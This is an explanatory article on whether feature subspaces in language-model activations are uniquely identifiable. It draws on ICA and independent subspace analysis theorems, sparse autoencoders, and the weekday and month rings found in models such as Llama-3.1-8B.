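# Identifiability of feature subspaces in learned representations and what it means for interpretability

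## What is a feature subspace, and what would make it identifiable?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers. A feature subspace is the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space within those numbers along which one property of the input varies. Finding such subspaces is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by analysing their internal parts. Researchers split a language model's internal state into pieces, give each piece a meaning such as "day of the week", and then explain or alter the model's behaviour in those terms. They assume that the split is a fact about the network, but it may not be. If several splits fit the same numbers equally well, the published one depends partly on the algorithm, its settings or its random starting point. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the data and the model's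 assumptions allow only one answer for it, apart from some harmless changes. They have studied the problem for decades, largely in work on finding hidden factors and separating mixed signals.

### Activations, directions and superposition

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one input position. This vector has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so each activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being in French.

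The simplest arrangement would give each feature its own coordinate, but in large language models this seems to be rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, work instead with the hypothesis that features correspond to directions. If feature i has direction Wᵢ and strength fᵢ, the activation is

x = f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + f₃W₃ + …

Part of the evidence that features correspond to directions is an old finding that the word vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". The coordinate axes themselves may mean nothing. If every word vector is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read those vectors by M⁻¹, the model's outputs stay the same. So where the architecture doesn't treat individual coordinates differently, a researcher can't rely on the axes to find the meaningful directions.

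A representation can also have more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was active. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions by using non-orthogonal directions is called superposition. Features stored this way can interfere, because an active feature also registers weakly along its neighbours' directions, but features that are rarely active together rarely disrupt each other. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such features, since the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

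Superposition makes the uniqueness problem harder. When five features are arranged as a pentagon in a plane, each point has only two coordinates but five unknown feature strengths, so infinitely many combinations of strengths produce the same point. Narrowing the choice requires a further assumption, usually that few features are active at once.

### Features that need several dimensions

Some features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in calendar order around a circle, which requires a plane. Any two one-dimensional features also span a plane, so they needed a criterion to distinguish a two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits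 it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds an example of parts that are never active together. The statistical theory of independent subspaces considers only independence, and calls a group of sources irreducible if no linear change of coordinates can split it into smaller independent groups.

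With such features the sum becomes x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, where each fᵢ is a short vector and the columns of the matrix Vᵢ span the feature subspace. If we rotate the columns of Vᵢ within that subspace and rotate fᵢ to compensate, x does not change. Because of this rotational ambiguity, we can recover at most the subspace, unless a further assumption determines the axes.

Whether every point in the plane means something is a separate question. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between two weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B represent anything, such as a time of day. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation along the ring hardly changed the model's predicted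 hour. The three researchers interpret these results as evidence that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. The results are compatible with the plane but not with a continuous variable encoded in it, at least for weekdays.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

The usual tool for finding directions without labels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. In the form that Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use, it computes

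z = σ(W(x − b)),  x̂ = Dz + b′

Here x is the activation, W is a learned matrix, b and b′ are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The columns of D are directions called atoms (SAE papers also call them latents, features or concepts), and there are many more atoms than x has dimensions. The code z lists how strongly the SAE uses each atom for this input. In the popular TopK version, σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Other versions add a penalty λR(z) that grows with the number or size of the non-zero entries.

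The objective rewards only accurate reconstruction from few atoms, so it is a further hypothesis that the atoms correspond to anything the model represents. Each atom is also a single direction, so to find the weekday circle, Engels and colleagues had to group atoms that point in similar directions and look at what each group reconstructs together. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) searches for subspaces directly by learning a rotation of the whole activation space and then dividing the rotated coordinates into blocks.

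### Identifiability, with a disc and a square

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions P_θ indexed by parameters θ. The model is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions, that is, if P_θ₁ = P_θ₂ implies θ₁ = θ₂. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same coin as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. More tosses or a better algorithm cannot determine μ and σ separately, because identifiability is a property of the model, not the estimation method.

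Strict uniqueness is usually unattainable, so theorems guarantee uniqueness *up to* a stated set of changes. Each change that can't be ruled out from the data and assumptions is called an indeterminacy. In independent component analysis (ICA), the observed data are x = As, where the entries of s are independent one-dimensional sources and A is an unknown mixing matrix. The order, scale and sign of the sources are arbitrary. For example, doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x unchanged. Few people object to these indeterminacies, but a rotation would be more serious because it blends the sources into each other.

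Two dimensions are enough to see when a rotation can hide. Take two independent Gaussian sources, each with mean zero and variance one. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The data form a round cloud. Turn it by any angle and the distribution is the same, and the new coordinates are again independent Gaussians of variance one. Every pair of perpendicular axes is therefore as good a candidate for the sources as every other, and the true pair has left no trace.

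Now let each source be uniform between −√3 and √3, which also gives variance one. Together, the two sources fill a square. In *Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) mix them with a matrix whose columns are (2, 2) and (3, 1), which turns the square into a parallelogram with edges parallel to those columns. The mixing can therefore be read off a plot of the mixed data.

Practical methods start with whitening, a linear rescaling that gives the data uncorrelated coordinates of unit variance. This turns the parallelogram back into a square rotated by an unknown angle, which is all that remains to find. One way to find it uses kurtosis, the fourth moment of a unit-variance variable minus three, which is zero for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform variable. Along a direction at angle θ to the first source, the kurtosis of the square is −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is −1.2 along either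 source and −0.6 halfway between them, so the sources lie along the directions where kurtosis is lowest. For the Gaussian cloud, kurtosis is zero in every direction, so it can't identify the angle. For the square, the sources can be recovered up to order and sign, because the eight rotations and reflections that map the square onto itself only swap the sources or flip their signs.

Mutual information is a more general measure. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Total correlation extends it to several parts. If entropy measures unpredictability, total correlation is the sum of the parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole. (Hyvärinen and Oja call this quantity mutual information too.) A rotation leaves the entropy of the whole unchanged, so minimising total correlation over rotations means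 finding the parts whose entropies have the smallest sum. The parts may be single axes or whole subspaces, and Huang and Hahn partly use this argument to justify their block-finding method.

The weekdays, idealised as seven equally spaced points on a circle, differ from both the disc and the square. Their two coordinates are uncorrelated at every rotation of the axes but never independent, because independent coordinates would put the points on a full rectangular grid, which seven points on a circle cannot form. The plane therefore does not split into independent coordinates. With four points, it can. Hyvärinen and Oja use (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) as an example of coordinates that are uncorrelated but dependent. Rotating these points by 45 degrees makes them the corners of an axis-aligned square, whose coordinates are as independent as two coin flips. A circular picture is therefore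 not enough to establish that a feature is irreducible.

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) is the version of ICA that looks for groups of sources, where different groups are independent but sources in the same group may be dependent. Under certain conditions, the irreducible groups are provably unique, although the axes inside them are not. Comparing two estimates of a subspace therefore requires a measure that ignores the choice of axes, such as principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already matched. All the angles are zero when the subspaces coincide.

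### Three things "unique" can mean

Researchers who claim to have found *the* subspace for a feature may mean that their method returns it on every run, that other methods return it too, or that it is the correct one. Interpretability papers often fail to distinguish these claims.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines two of them precisely. A model is statistically identifiable if any two optimal training runs yield representations f and f′ with ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε, where ε is a small tolerance and h belongs to a stated group of transformations, such as rotations or reorderings with sign changes. It is structurally identifiable if every optimal run satisfies ‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε, where u is the hidden quantity that generated the data. Both definitions assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Real training has neither,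 so a result that changes with the random seed may come from an optimiser stuck in a poor solution rather than a model with several equally good ones.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that we can test whether methods agree without assuming that a true u exists, by checking whether SAEs of different designs, or SAEs and supervised methods, converge on equivalent features. There is reason to expect that they often won't. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show in *Projecting Assumptions* that each SAE design carries its own assumption about how concepts lie in activation space, so two designs could disagree even if each gives the same result on every run. An SAE with a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all have the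 same number of dimensions.

A "correct" subspace could mean the one that reflects how the data arose or the one the network computes with, and these may differ. The best-studied case is again the circles that represent weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models use them to answer questions like "what day is two days after Monday?". Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, with the same machinery it uses for plain numbers, and only then converting 14 to February. The inputs combine at layer 18, at the last token of the prompt, but a circle for the answer is not reliably detectable there until layers 22 to 25. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because altering the circle that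 encodes the input day should change the answer whether the model rotates around the circle or adds numbers. But the model does the arithmetic outside the circle, which encodes only the inputs and outputs.

Repeatability is the easiest of these properties to measure, and a failure there is damaging. Suppose two runs return planes whose largest principal angle is 40 degrees. Their largest principal angles to the true plane must add up to at least 40 degrees, so at least one run is off by 20 degrees or more. A researcher who has only one of the runs cannot tell whether it is that far off. The same reasoning applies if we replace the true plane with another method's answer or the plane the network uses.

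Whether a method's features count as identifiable depends on what one compares, since they can fail to match across runs up to reordering but still match up to rotation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that a curved, multi-dimensional concept admits many equally valid sets of atoms, so the atoms may change between runs while the geometry they cover stays the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports something similar in trained SAEs, where atoms span reproducible subspaces even when they do not recur individually.

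Passing, however, establishes very little. Principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, gives the same axes every time on the parallelogram described above, but they match neither source. Its first axis points at about 30 degrees, while the true sources lie at 45 and 18 degrees. ICA disagrees with PCA on the same data. Even when two methods agree, their agreement does not prove that they are right, because methods that share a wrong assumption can share the resulting error.

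*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives reasons to be cautious about choosing one candidate subspace over another because its contents make sense to a human reader. For example, SAEs produce apparently interpretable features even from transformers with random, untrained weights. There may also be no true answer to recover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, asks whether SAEs find the true underlying features, "if such features exist", or merely one of many mediocre decompositions. Even if they don't exist, researchers can still check whether a subspace reappears on a rerun, whether other methods find it, and whether the network uses it.

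## When is a split into independent subspaces unique?

A rotation can be detected in data drawn uniformly from a square, but not in a round Gaussian cloud. Comon published the general rule for one-dimensional sources in 1994. In the ICA model x = As, where x has mean zero and A is an invertible n × n matrix, the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns if at most one source is Gaussian. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) states the theorem for whitened data, where A must be orthogonal (a rotation or reflection). If the coordinates of As are at least pairwise independent, A can only reorder the sources and flip their signs.

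The proof uses the characteristic function φ(t) = E[exp(i t·s)], a Fourier transform of the distribution. For independent sources φ is a product with one factor per source, so its logarithm is a sum, K(t) = K₁(t₁) + K₂(t₂) + … The classical route goes through the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is Gaussian. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* has a simpler proof based on second derivatives, and two sources are enough to show the idea. K has no mixed second derivative, because each term depends on one coordinate only. If we rotate the whitened sources by an angle θ, the mixed derivative in the new coordinates is, up to sign,

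(K₁″(t₁) − K₂″(t₂)) sin θ cos θ

The new coordinates can be independent only if this is zero everywhere. Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, K₁″(t₁) must then equal K₂″(t₂) for all t₁ and t₂, so both must be the same constant. K₁ and K₂ are then quadratic, and only Gaussian variables have a quadratic K. Any other rotation can therefore preserve independence only if both sources are Gaussian, so having just one Gaussian source doesn't make the split ambiguous.

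### From single sources to groups

ICA assumes that all coordinates are independent, so it cannot model a feature like the day of the week, whose two coordinates depend on each other. In 1998 Cardoso proposed multidimensional ICA, now usually called ISA, for such cases. The equation is still x = As, but s now consists of independent groups of coordinates, s = (s₁, …, s_k). For example, at a party where several groups of people talk about unrelated topics, the voices within each conversation are related to each other but not to those in other conversations.

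Cardoso argued from geometry and gave no conditions under which the groups are identifiable. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied a special case to natural images, using groups of equal size and an explicit model of the dependence inside each group. *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis* (Theis, 2004) proves uniqueness for groups of equal size, using a vector version of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem.

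Requiring equal sizes is a severe restriction for neural networks, where a plane that represents weekdays may exist alongside features that need only one dimension. Nobody knows the sizes in advance either. But if we require only independence, the split is no longer unique. For example, we can pair four independent non-Gaussian sources as {1, 2} and {3, 4}, as {1, 3} and {2, 4}, or as {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Each pairing gives a different pair of independent planes. We can also put all four sources into one group. The ambiguity arises because the groups in these splits can be divided further.

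### Theis's uniqueness theorems

In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), Theis removed the ambiguity by requiring that the groups be irreducible, meaning that no linear change of coordinates can split them into smaller independent groups. He calls a random vector Y an independent component of X if X = A(Y, Z) for some invertible matrix A and some Z independent of Y. An independent subspace analysis (ISA) of X is an invertible matrix W for which WX = (S₁, …, S_k), where the Sᵢ are irreducible and mutually independent. The definition does not fix the number or sizes of the groups.

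With these definitions, Theis states two uniqueness theorems:

- **Without Gaussian parts.** If X has a finite covariance matrix and no Gaussian independent component, then an ISA of X exists. It is unique except for the order of groups of the same dimension and an invertible linear map within each group.
- **In general.** If X has a finite covariance matrix, then an ISA of X exists. It is unique except for the order of groups of the same dimension, an invertible linear map within each group, and an invertible linear map within the Gaussian part as a whole.

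The data therefore also determine the group sizes. The four sources above now have only one valid split, into four groups of size one.

Existence is easy to prove, because if X can't be split at all, X itself is the only group. Uniqueness took longer to prove. Theis's 2006 paper gave only a short sketch of the proof, for lack of space. Gutch and Theis still described a general proof as an open question in *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007), where they sketched one. They returned to the problem in a journal article, *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (2012).

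The Gaussian part needs separate treatment because, as in the round cloud, the data do not determine any axes inside it. C. Radhakrishna Rao had already proved the related result that a vector built linearly from independent variables is the sum of two independent parts, a non-Gaussian one whose linear structure is unique and a Gaussian one whose linear structure is not. Theis's general theorem similarly separates out the Gaussian part first and then applies the non-Gaussian theorem to the remainder.

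This works only if the separation itself is unique. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller (2011) proved in *Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* that the separation is unique exactly when the non-Gaussian part has the smallest possible dimension. Suppose the true signal fills three of ten dimensions and a researcher asks for four. The fourth must come from the seven Gaussian dimensions, and any of them will do, so the four-dimensional signal subspace is not unique. A direction belongs to the Gaussian part only if its coordinate is Gaussian and independent of all the others. A coordinate with a bell-shaped histogram still belongs to the signal if, for example, it controls how widely another coordinate varies.

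### How the proof works

Theis reduces the theorem to the claim that any irreducible independent component of X must be one of the Sᵢ, up to an invertible map. He then factorises the characteristic function. The second-derivative argument for two sources also extends to groups, and it shows clearly where each assumption is used.

Suppose whitened data have two splits, S and T, into irreducible groups. In the coordinates of S, let H(t) be the matrix of second derivatives of K, and let P be the matrix that projects onto the subspace of one group of T.

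1. The groups of S are independent, so H(t) is block diagonal, and its block Hᵢ depends only on tᵢ, the coordinates of group i. The groups of T are independent too, so K has no mixed derivatives between the subspace of P and its perpendicular complement. This means that H(t)P = PH(t).
2. For two different groups i and j of S, this equation contains the block Hᵢ(tᵢ)Pᵢⱼ = PᵢⱼHⱼ(tⱼ). The left side depends only on tᵢ and the right side only on tⱼ, so both are constant. Whitening makes H(0) equal to −I, so the constant is −Pᵢⱼ.
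3. If Pᵢⱼ had a non-zero column v, then Hᵢ(tᵢ)v = −v would hold for every tᵢ. Along v, K would be the quadratic function of a Gaussian, with no mixed derivatives linking v to the perpendicular directions. Group i would then contain an independent Gaussian part, which the theorem rules out. So Pᵢⱼ = 0, and P acts on each group of S separately.
4. If P kept only part of group i, K would separate into one function of the part kept and another of the part dropped. Group i would then be reducible. So P keeps or drops whole groups of S, and because the chosen group of T is itself irreducible, P keeps exactly one.

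Every group of T therefore coincides with a group of S. Finite covariance makes whitening possible and ensures the second derivatives exist. Step 3 requires the exclusion of Gaussians, and step 4 requires irreducibility. The argument is only a sketch, because the logarithm K is undefined wherever φ is zero. Theis and colleagues handle the same problem in their proof about the Gaussian part by taking logarithms only locally.

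### What the theorem fixes in activation space

The columns of A split into blocks A₁, …, A_k, one for each group. An invertible map within group i changes the columns of Aᵢ but not the subspace they span. So the theorem identifies the column span of each block, which is the feature subspace, but not its basis.

It also fixes a second family of subspaces. We read group i from an activation x by multiplying x by Wᵢ, the corresponding rows of W = A⁻¹. The span of these rows is also unique, but it usually differs from the span of Aᵢ. In Hyvärinen and Oja's parallelogram example, the mixing columns are (2, 2) and (3, 1), so the first source moves the data along (2, 2). The row of W that reads this source must be perpendicular to (3, 1) so that the second source doesn't affect the result. That row is therefore proportional to (−1, 3), which is 63 degrees away from (2, 2). A researcher needs the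 column span to change a feature and the row span to measure it.

Whitening makes the two coincide, because W is then the transpose of A. It also makes the subspaces of different groups perpendicular, even if they aren't in the original activations. A method that only rotates unwhitened activations can't represent the parallelogram's sources, because their directions are not perpendicular.

The theorem requires A to be square and invertible, so the dimensions of all the groups must add up to the dimension of the activation, which is 768 for the smallest GPT-2. This excludes superposition. If the features are independent and not in superposition, any two correct ISA solutions must contain the same subspaces, whatever algorithms produced them.

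### Computing the split by joint block diagonalisation

After whitening, the task is to find the orthogonal matrix that makes the groups independent. The direct approach is to minimise the total correlation between the groups, but estimating entropies in several dimensions takes a lot of computation, so most practical methods use a shortcut.

One shortcut replaces independence by a condition on fourth moments. For whitened data x and any n × n matrix M, define

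C(M) = E[(xᵀMx) xxᵀ] − M − Mᵀ − tr(M) I

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M. The subtracted terms are what a Gaussian would produce, so for Gaussian data C(M) is zero. The entries of C(M) are sums of fourth-order cumulants, which generalise kurtosis to several variables at once. Garrote-López and Stephenson show that a cumulant is zero whenever its variables come from two or more independent groups. In the coordinates of the true groups, C(M) is therefore block diagonal for every M, with one block per group. In the mixed coordinates it generally is not, and joint block diagonalisation means finding one rotation that makes many such matrices block diagonal together.

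Theis used this idea to extend JADE, an ICA method, into an algorithm called SJADE. It first ignores the blocks and looks for the rotation that makes all the matrices as close to diagonal as possible. It then averages the rotated matrices and sets small entries to zero. Finally, it reorders the coordinates so that the remaining entries form blocks along the diagonal, which give the groups and their sizes.

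Theis proved part of what is needed to justify this. He showed that a rotation is a local minimum of the first stage's cost if it makes all the matrices exactly block diagonal and, within each block, as diagonal as possible. He did not prove that it is the global minimum, and the cost might have other local minima where the search gets stuck.

The fourth-order shortcut also loses information. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) note in *Beyond independent component analysis* that cumulants of a given order identify independent sources only if at most one source has a zero cumulant of that order. At order four, this means at most one source may have zero kurtosis. Some non-Gaussian distributions have zero kurtosis, so two such sources would be identifiable by Comon's theorem, but an algorithm that uses only fourth moments could not separate them.

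In Theis's simulations, the subspaces were easier to recover than the group sizes. He first tested the block-finding step on 100 artificial 40 × 40 matrices with blocks of sizes 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The method found all the sizes despite added noise. He then ran the full algorithm on 10,000 samples of mixed sources with group sizes 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, where the larger groups had distributions shaped like letters or solid figures. It returned sizes 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 because it had split one of the planes into two lines. Joining those lines restored the plane, but Theis needed the true sources to know which two lines to join. He also found the method quite sensitive to the threshold for small entries.

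A third test included two Gaussian sources, one uniform source and one irreducible plane, with 100,000 samples in each of 100 runs. Recovery was nearly perfect in 99 runs and failed completely in one. For the simpler task of estimating how many dimensions are non-Gaussian, Theis and colleagues compared the data with simulated Gaussian data of the same size. In 100 runs on each of seven synthetic mixtures, their estimate was never off by more than one dimension.

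### ICA followed by grouping

The other shortcut is to run ordinary ICA, even though its model is wrong, and then sort the resulting coordinates into groups. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues, in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, explain the idea by splitting the ISA cost into two terms:

total correlation between groups = total correlation between all single coordinates − sum of the total correlations within groups

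ICA minimises the first term on the right. Reordering the coordinates does not affect that term, so the second step searches for the grouping with the most dependence within groups. The formula does not guarantee that the two steps together minimise the whole expression. A better ISA solution might have a slightly worse first term but a much larger second one. Cardoso had nevertheless noticed that the procedure often works.

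Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* (2006), proved that it does work if each group satisfies an entropy condition. Let u₁, …, u_d be the coordinates of one group and H the entropy. The condition is

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

for all weights whose squares add up to one. In other words, looking at the group from an oblique direction must never give a less random variable than the weighted average of its axes. The axes don't have to be the ones in which the sources were first written down. It is enough if some perpendicular axes inside the group satisfy the condition.

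The proof takes any rotation of the sources and considers one of its coordinates, which is a sum of independent contributions from different groups. The entropy power inequality gives a lower bound on the entropy of this sum, and the condition above then gives a lower bound for each group's contribution. Adding up all the coordinates shows that no rotation has a smaller sum of entropies than the original source coordinates. These coordinates are therefore among the solutions of the ICA problem, and only the grouping remains to be found. The proof also covers groups of unequal sizes. *Separation Theorem for K-Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, a longer version, extends it to complex-valued sources.

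Several kinds of group satisfy the condition:

- groups with a spherical or elliptical distribution, because after whitening they look the same from every direction, so both sides are equal;
- two-dimensional groups whose distribution does not change under a rotation by 90 degrees;
- two-dimensional groups that meet a criterion for weak dependence due to Takano.

Language models form rings for calendar terms. If we idealise the months as twelve equally likely points, evenly spaced on a circle and slightly blurred in all directions, a quarter turn maps the pattern onto itself, so the theorem applies. A quarter turn changes the pattern of the seven weekdays, so the 90-degree criterion doesn't guarantee that ICA followed by grouping will find the weekday plane. It may still do so, because the criteria are sufficient but not necessary.

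Póczos and colleagues wrote in 2007 that there was no proof yet for general sources, and they called the extent of the phenomenon an open issue. The theorem also applies to the exact minimum of the sum of entropies, so it does not directly cover an ICA program that optimises another measure, such as kurtosis.

The grouping step can also fail, because many programs cluster ICA coordinates by measuring only the dependence between pairs. Pairwise independence is enough for ICA, by Comon's theorem, but not for ISA. For example, if the points (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1) are equally likely, any two coordinates are independent, but together they determine the third. The three coordinates form an irreducible group, because a product of distributions on a line and a plane would need at least six points. A program that checks only pairs would still report three one-dimensional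 features.

Póczos and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise measures can fail, but they found that such methods work well in many practical cases. In one simulation, they correctly recovered ten groups of two to five dimensions, 30 dimensions in all, from 30,000 samples. They also applied the method to 4,800 computer-generated images of faces, reduced to 60 dimensions. They searched for four subspaces and found groups that corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the facial profile and the eyes. This test is closer to interpretability research because the true groups are unknown. However, they chose the number four themselves, and the groups' match to recognisable face parts does not show that they are independent.

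With a limited sample, the result can depend on the method even when the data satisfy the ISA model exactly. In *Independent Subspace Analysis Using Three Scatter Matrices*, Nordhausen and Oja (2011) mixed a one-dimensional source with two two-dimensional sources and drew 1,000 samples. Their method uses two measures of spread for the ICA step and a third to find the groups. The ordinary covariance matrix combined with a matrix of fourth moments gave poor estimates of the two-dimensional sources, while a pair of more robust measures worked much better. For the poorly estimated components, one choice of third measure revealed the groups and another did not. With unlimited data, all these choices would be equally valid if their assumptions held. Nordhausen and Oja advise trying several combinations on real data.

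### When the data do not fit the model

Theis also tested what happens when the model is wrong. He mixed data from one irreducible plane and one single source, then ran FastICA, JADE and Extended Infomax, three ICA algorithms designed to recover three single sources. None of them recovered the original mixing matrix in any of 100 runs. This failure was partly inevitable, since the data contain no unique pair of axes inside the plane. But JADE and Extended Infomax found the correct subspaces once their coordinates were put in the right order. Theis does not report the same for FastICA. He explains JADE's success by the result on local minima, because SJADE is JADE with a grouping step added.

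This leads him to a more general warning about applying ICA to data that do not consist of independent sources, as researchers often do in the hope of finding components that are "as independent as possible". The uniqueness theorem does not apply to such data, so the answer depends on the algorithm and on the measure of dependence that it minimises. Exact independence is the same under every proper measure of dependence, but the ranking of imperfect solutions can differ.

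For example, suppose we describe the ideal ring of seven weekdays by two single coordinates. With unit variance, the ring's kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, so a method based on kurtosis cannot single out any axes. Total correlation is 2.81 bits for most pairs of axes but drops to 1.95 bits when one axis points at a weekday, because the other six days then coincide in pairs along that axis. There are seven such pairs of axes, one for each day, and they are equally good. Neither measure finds independent coordinates, because none exist.

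Theis's general ISA avoids this problem in theory, since every random vector with finite covariance has a unique split into irreducible groups. But if every part of the data depends even slightly on every other part, the unique answer is a single group that fills the whole space. Sampling errors have the same effect, because in a finite sample the matrices are never exactly block diagonal and a strict search for blocks would always return one block. Theis therefore accepts a split when the entries outside the blocks fall below a threshold. Higher thresholds give more, smaller groups. He called the choice of thresholds "non-trivial" and left adaptive methods for setting them to future work.

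## What stays undetermined inside a subspace?

The uniqueness theorems identify each irreducible group only up to an invertible linear map. Suppose one group contributes A₁s₁ to the activation, where the columns of A₁ span the feature subspace and s₁ lists the coordinates. For any invertible matrix L,

A₁s₁ = (A₁L⁻¹)(Ls₁)

so the columns A₁L⁻¹ and the coordinates Ls₁ produce exactly the same activations. If s₁ is independent of the other groups, so is Ls₁, and the data can't rule it out. In a plane, L has four free entries. Such a map can stretch, shear, rotate or mirror the coordinates, and Theis gives rotation and shearing as examples.

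Whitening removes much of this freedom. The covariance matrix of s₁ is then I, and that of Ls₁ is LLᵀ. For Ls₁ to be white too, LLᵀ must equal I, which means L is orthogonal. In two dimensions, this leaves one rotation angle and the choice of whether to reflect. In d dimensions, the number of free parameters falls from d² to d(d − 1)/2, which is 45 for a ten-dimensional group and zero for a one-dimensional group, where only the sign remains arbitrary.

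Szabó and Lőrincz (2006), in *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance*, tested their algorithm on 50 planes, each with data distributed uniformly over the shape of an English or Greek letter. From 30,000 mixed samples, it separated the planes with an error of 0.58%, where zero means every recovered plane contains exactly one letter. It recovered each letter only up to a rotation or reflection. An N on its side looks like a Z, so it may be impossible to tell from the recovered shape alone which of the two it was.

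### Seven weekdays on a circle

If the seven days of the week are equally frequent and evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, day k has coordinates cos θ and sin θ, where θ = 2πk/7. Both coordinates have mean zero and mean square 1/2, and their product has mean zero, so they are uncorrelated. If they were also independent, the mean of cos²θ·sin²θ would be the product of the two mean squares, 1/4. But cos θ·sin θ = ½ sin 2θ, so the actual mean is a quarter of the mean of sin²2θ, which is 1/8. The plane therefore doesn't split into independent parts along these axes.

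Other axes do no better. If we rotate them by an angle φ, the coordinates become cos(θ − φ) and sin(θ − φ), and the same mean is

1/8 − (1/8) · mean of cos(4θ − 4φ)

The last term vanishes because the seven angles 4θ are again evenly spaced around the circle, so the result is 1/8 for every φ. By the same argument, no average of a product of six or fewer coordinates depends on φ. Dependence on φ first appears at seventh order, where the mean of cos⁷(θ − φ) is cos(7φ)/64, which never exceeds 0.016. Kurtosis is a fourth-order measure, so it can't single out any axes for the ring.

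Before whitening, the ring may be an ellipse. If we double the first coordinate, Thursday and Friday are 0.87 apart and Tuesday and Wednesday 1.70, although all neighbouring days were equally far apart before. The angles change too. Neighbouring days on a regular ring are 51 degrees apart, but if we stretch the ring by a fifth in one direction, the gaps can range from 44 to 59 degrees. Gupta and colleagues measured almost exactly this range in Llama-3.1-8B, so we can't tell from the range alone whether the model spaces the days unevenly or merely stretches the plane.

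Language statistics give a reason to expect near-symmetric rings in real models. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) studies word embeddings, which are vectors that a simple model learns from how often words occur near each other. The paper assumes that the co-occurrence of two months, relative to how common each month is, depends only on the time between them. The matrix of these statistics then has sines and cosines as its eigenvectors, and the sine and cosine of each frequency share an eigenvalue. PCA ranks directions by eigenvalue, so it can find the plane they span but cannot determine the axes inside it. The exact form of the paper's theorem therefore holds only "up to orthogonal transformations within degenerate subspaces". For the seven days of the week, the theorem gives three such planes, with one, two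 and three cycles per week.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result to other symmetries, such as the transpositions and inversions that relate major and minor chords. For these symmetries, the embeddings consist of matrix elements of the symmetry group's irreducible representations, which are the smallest blocks of coordinates that the symmetry mixes among themselves.

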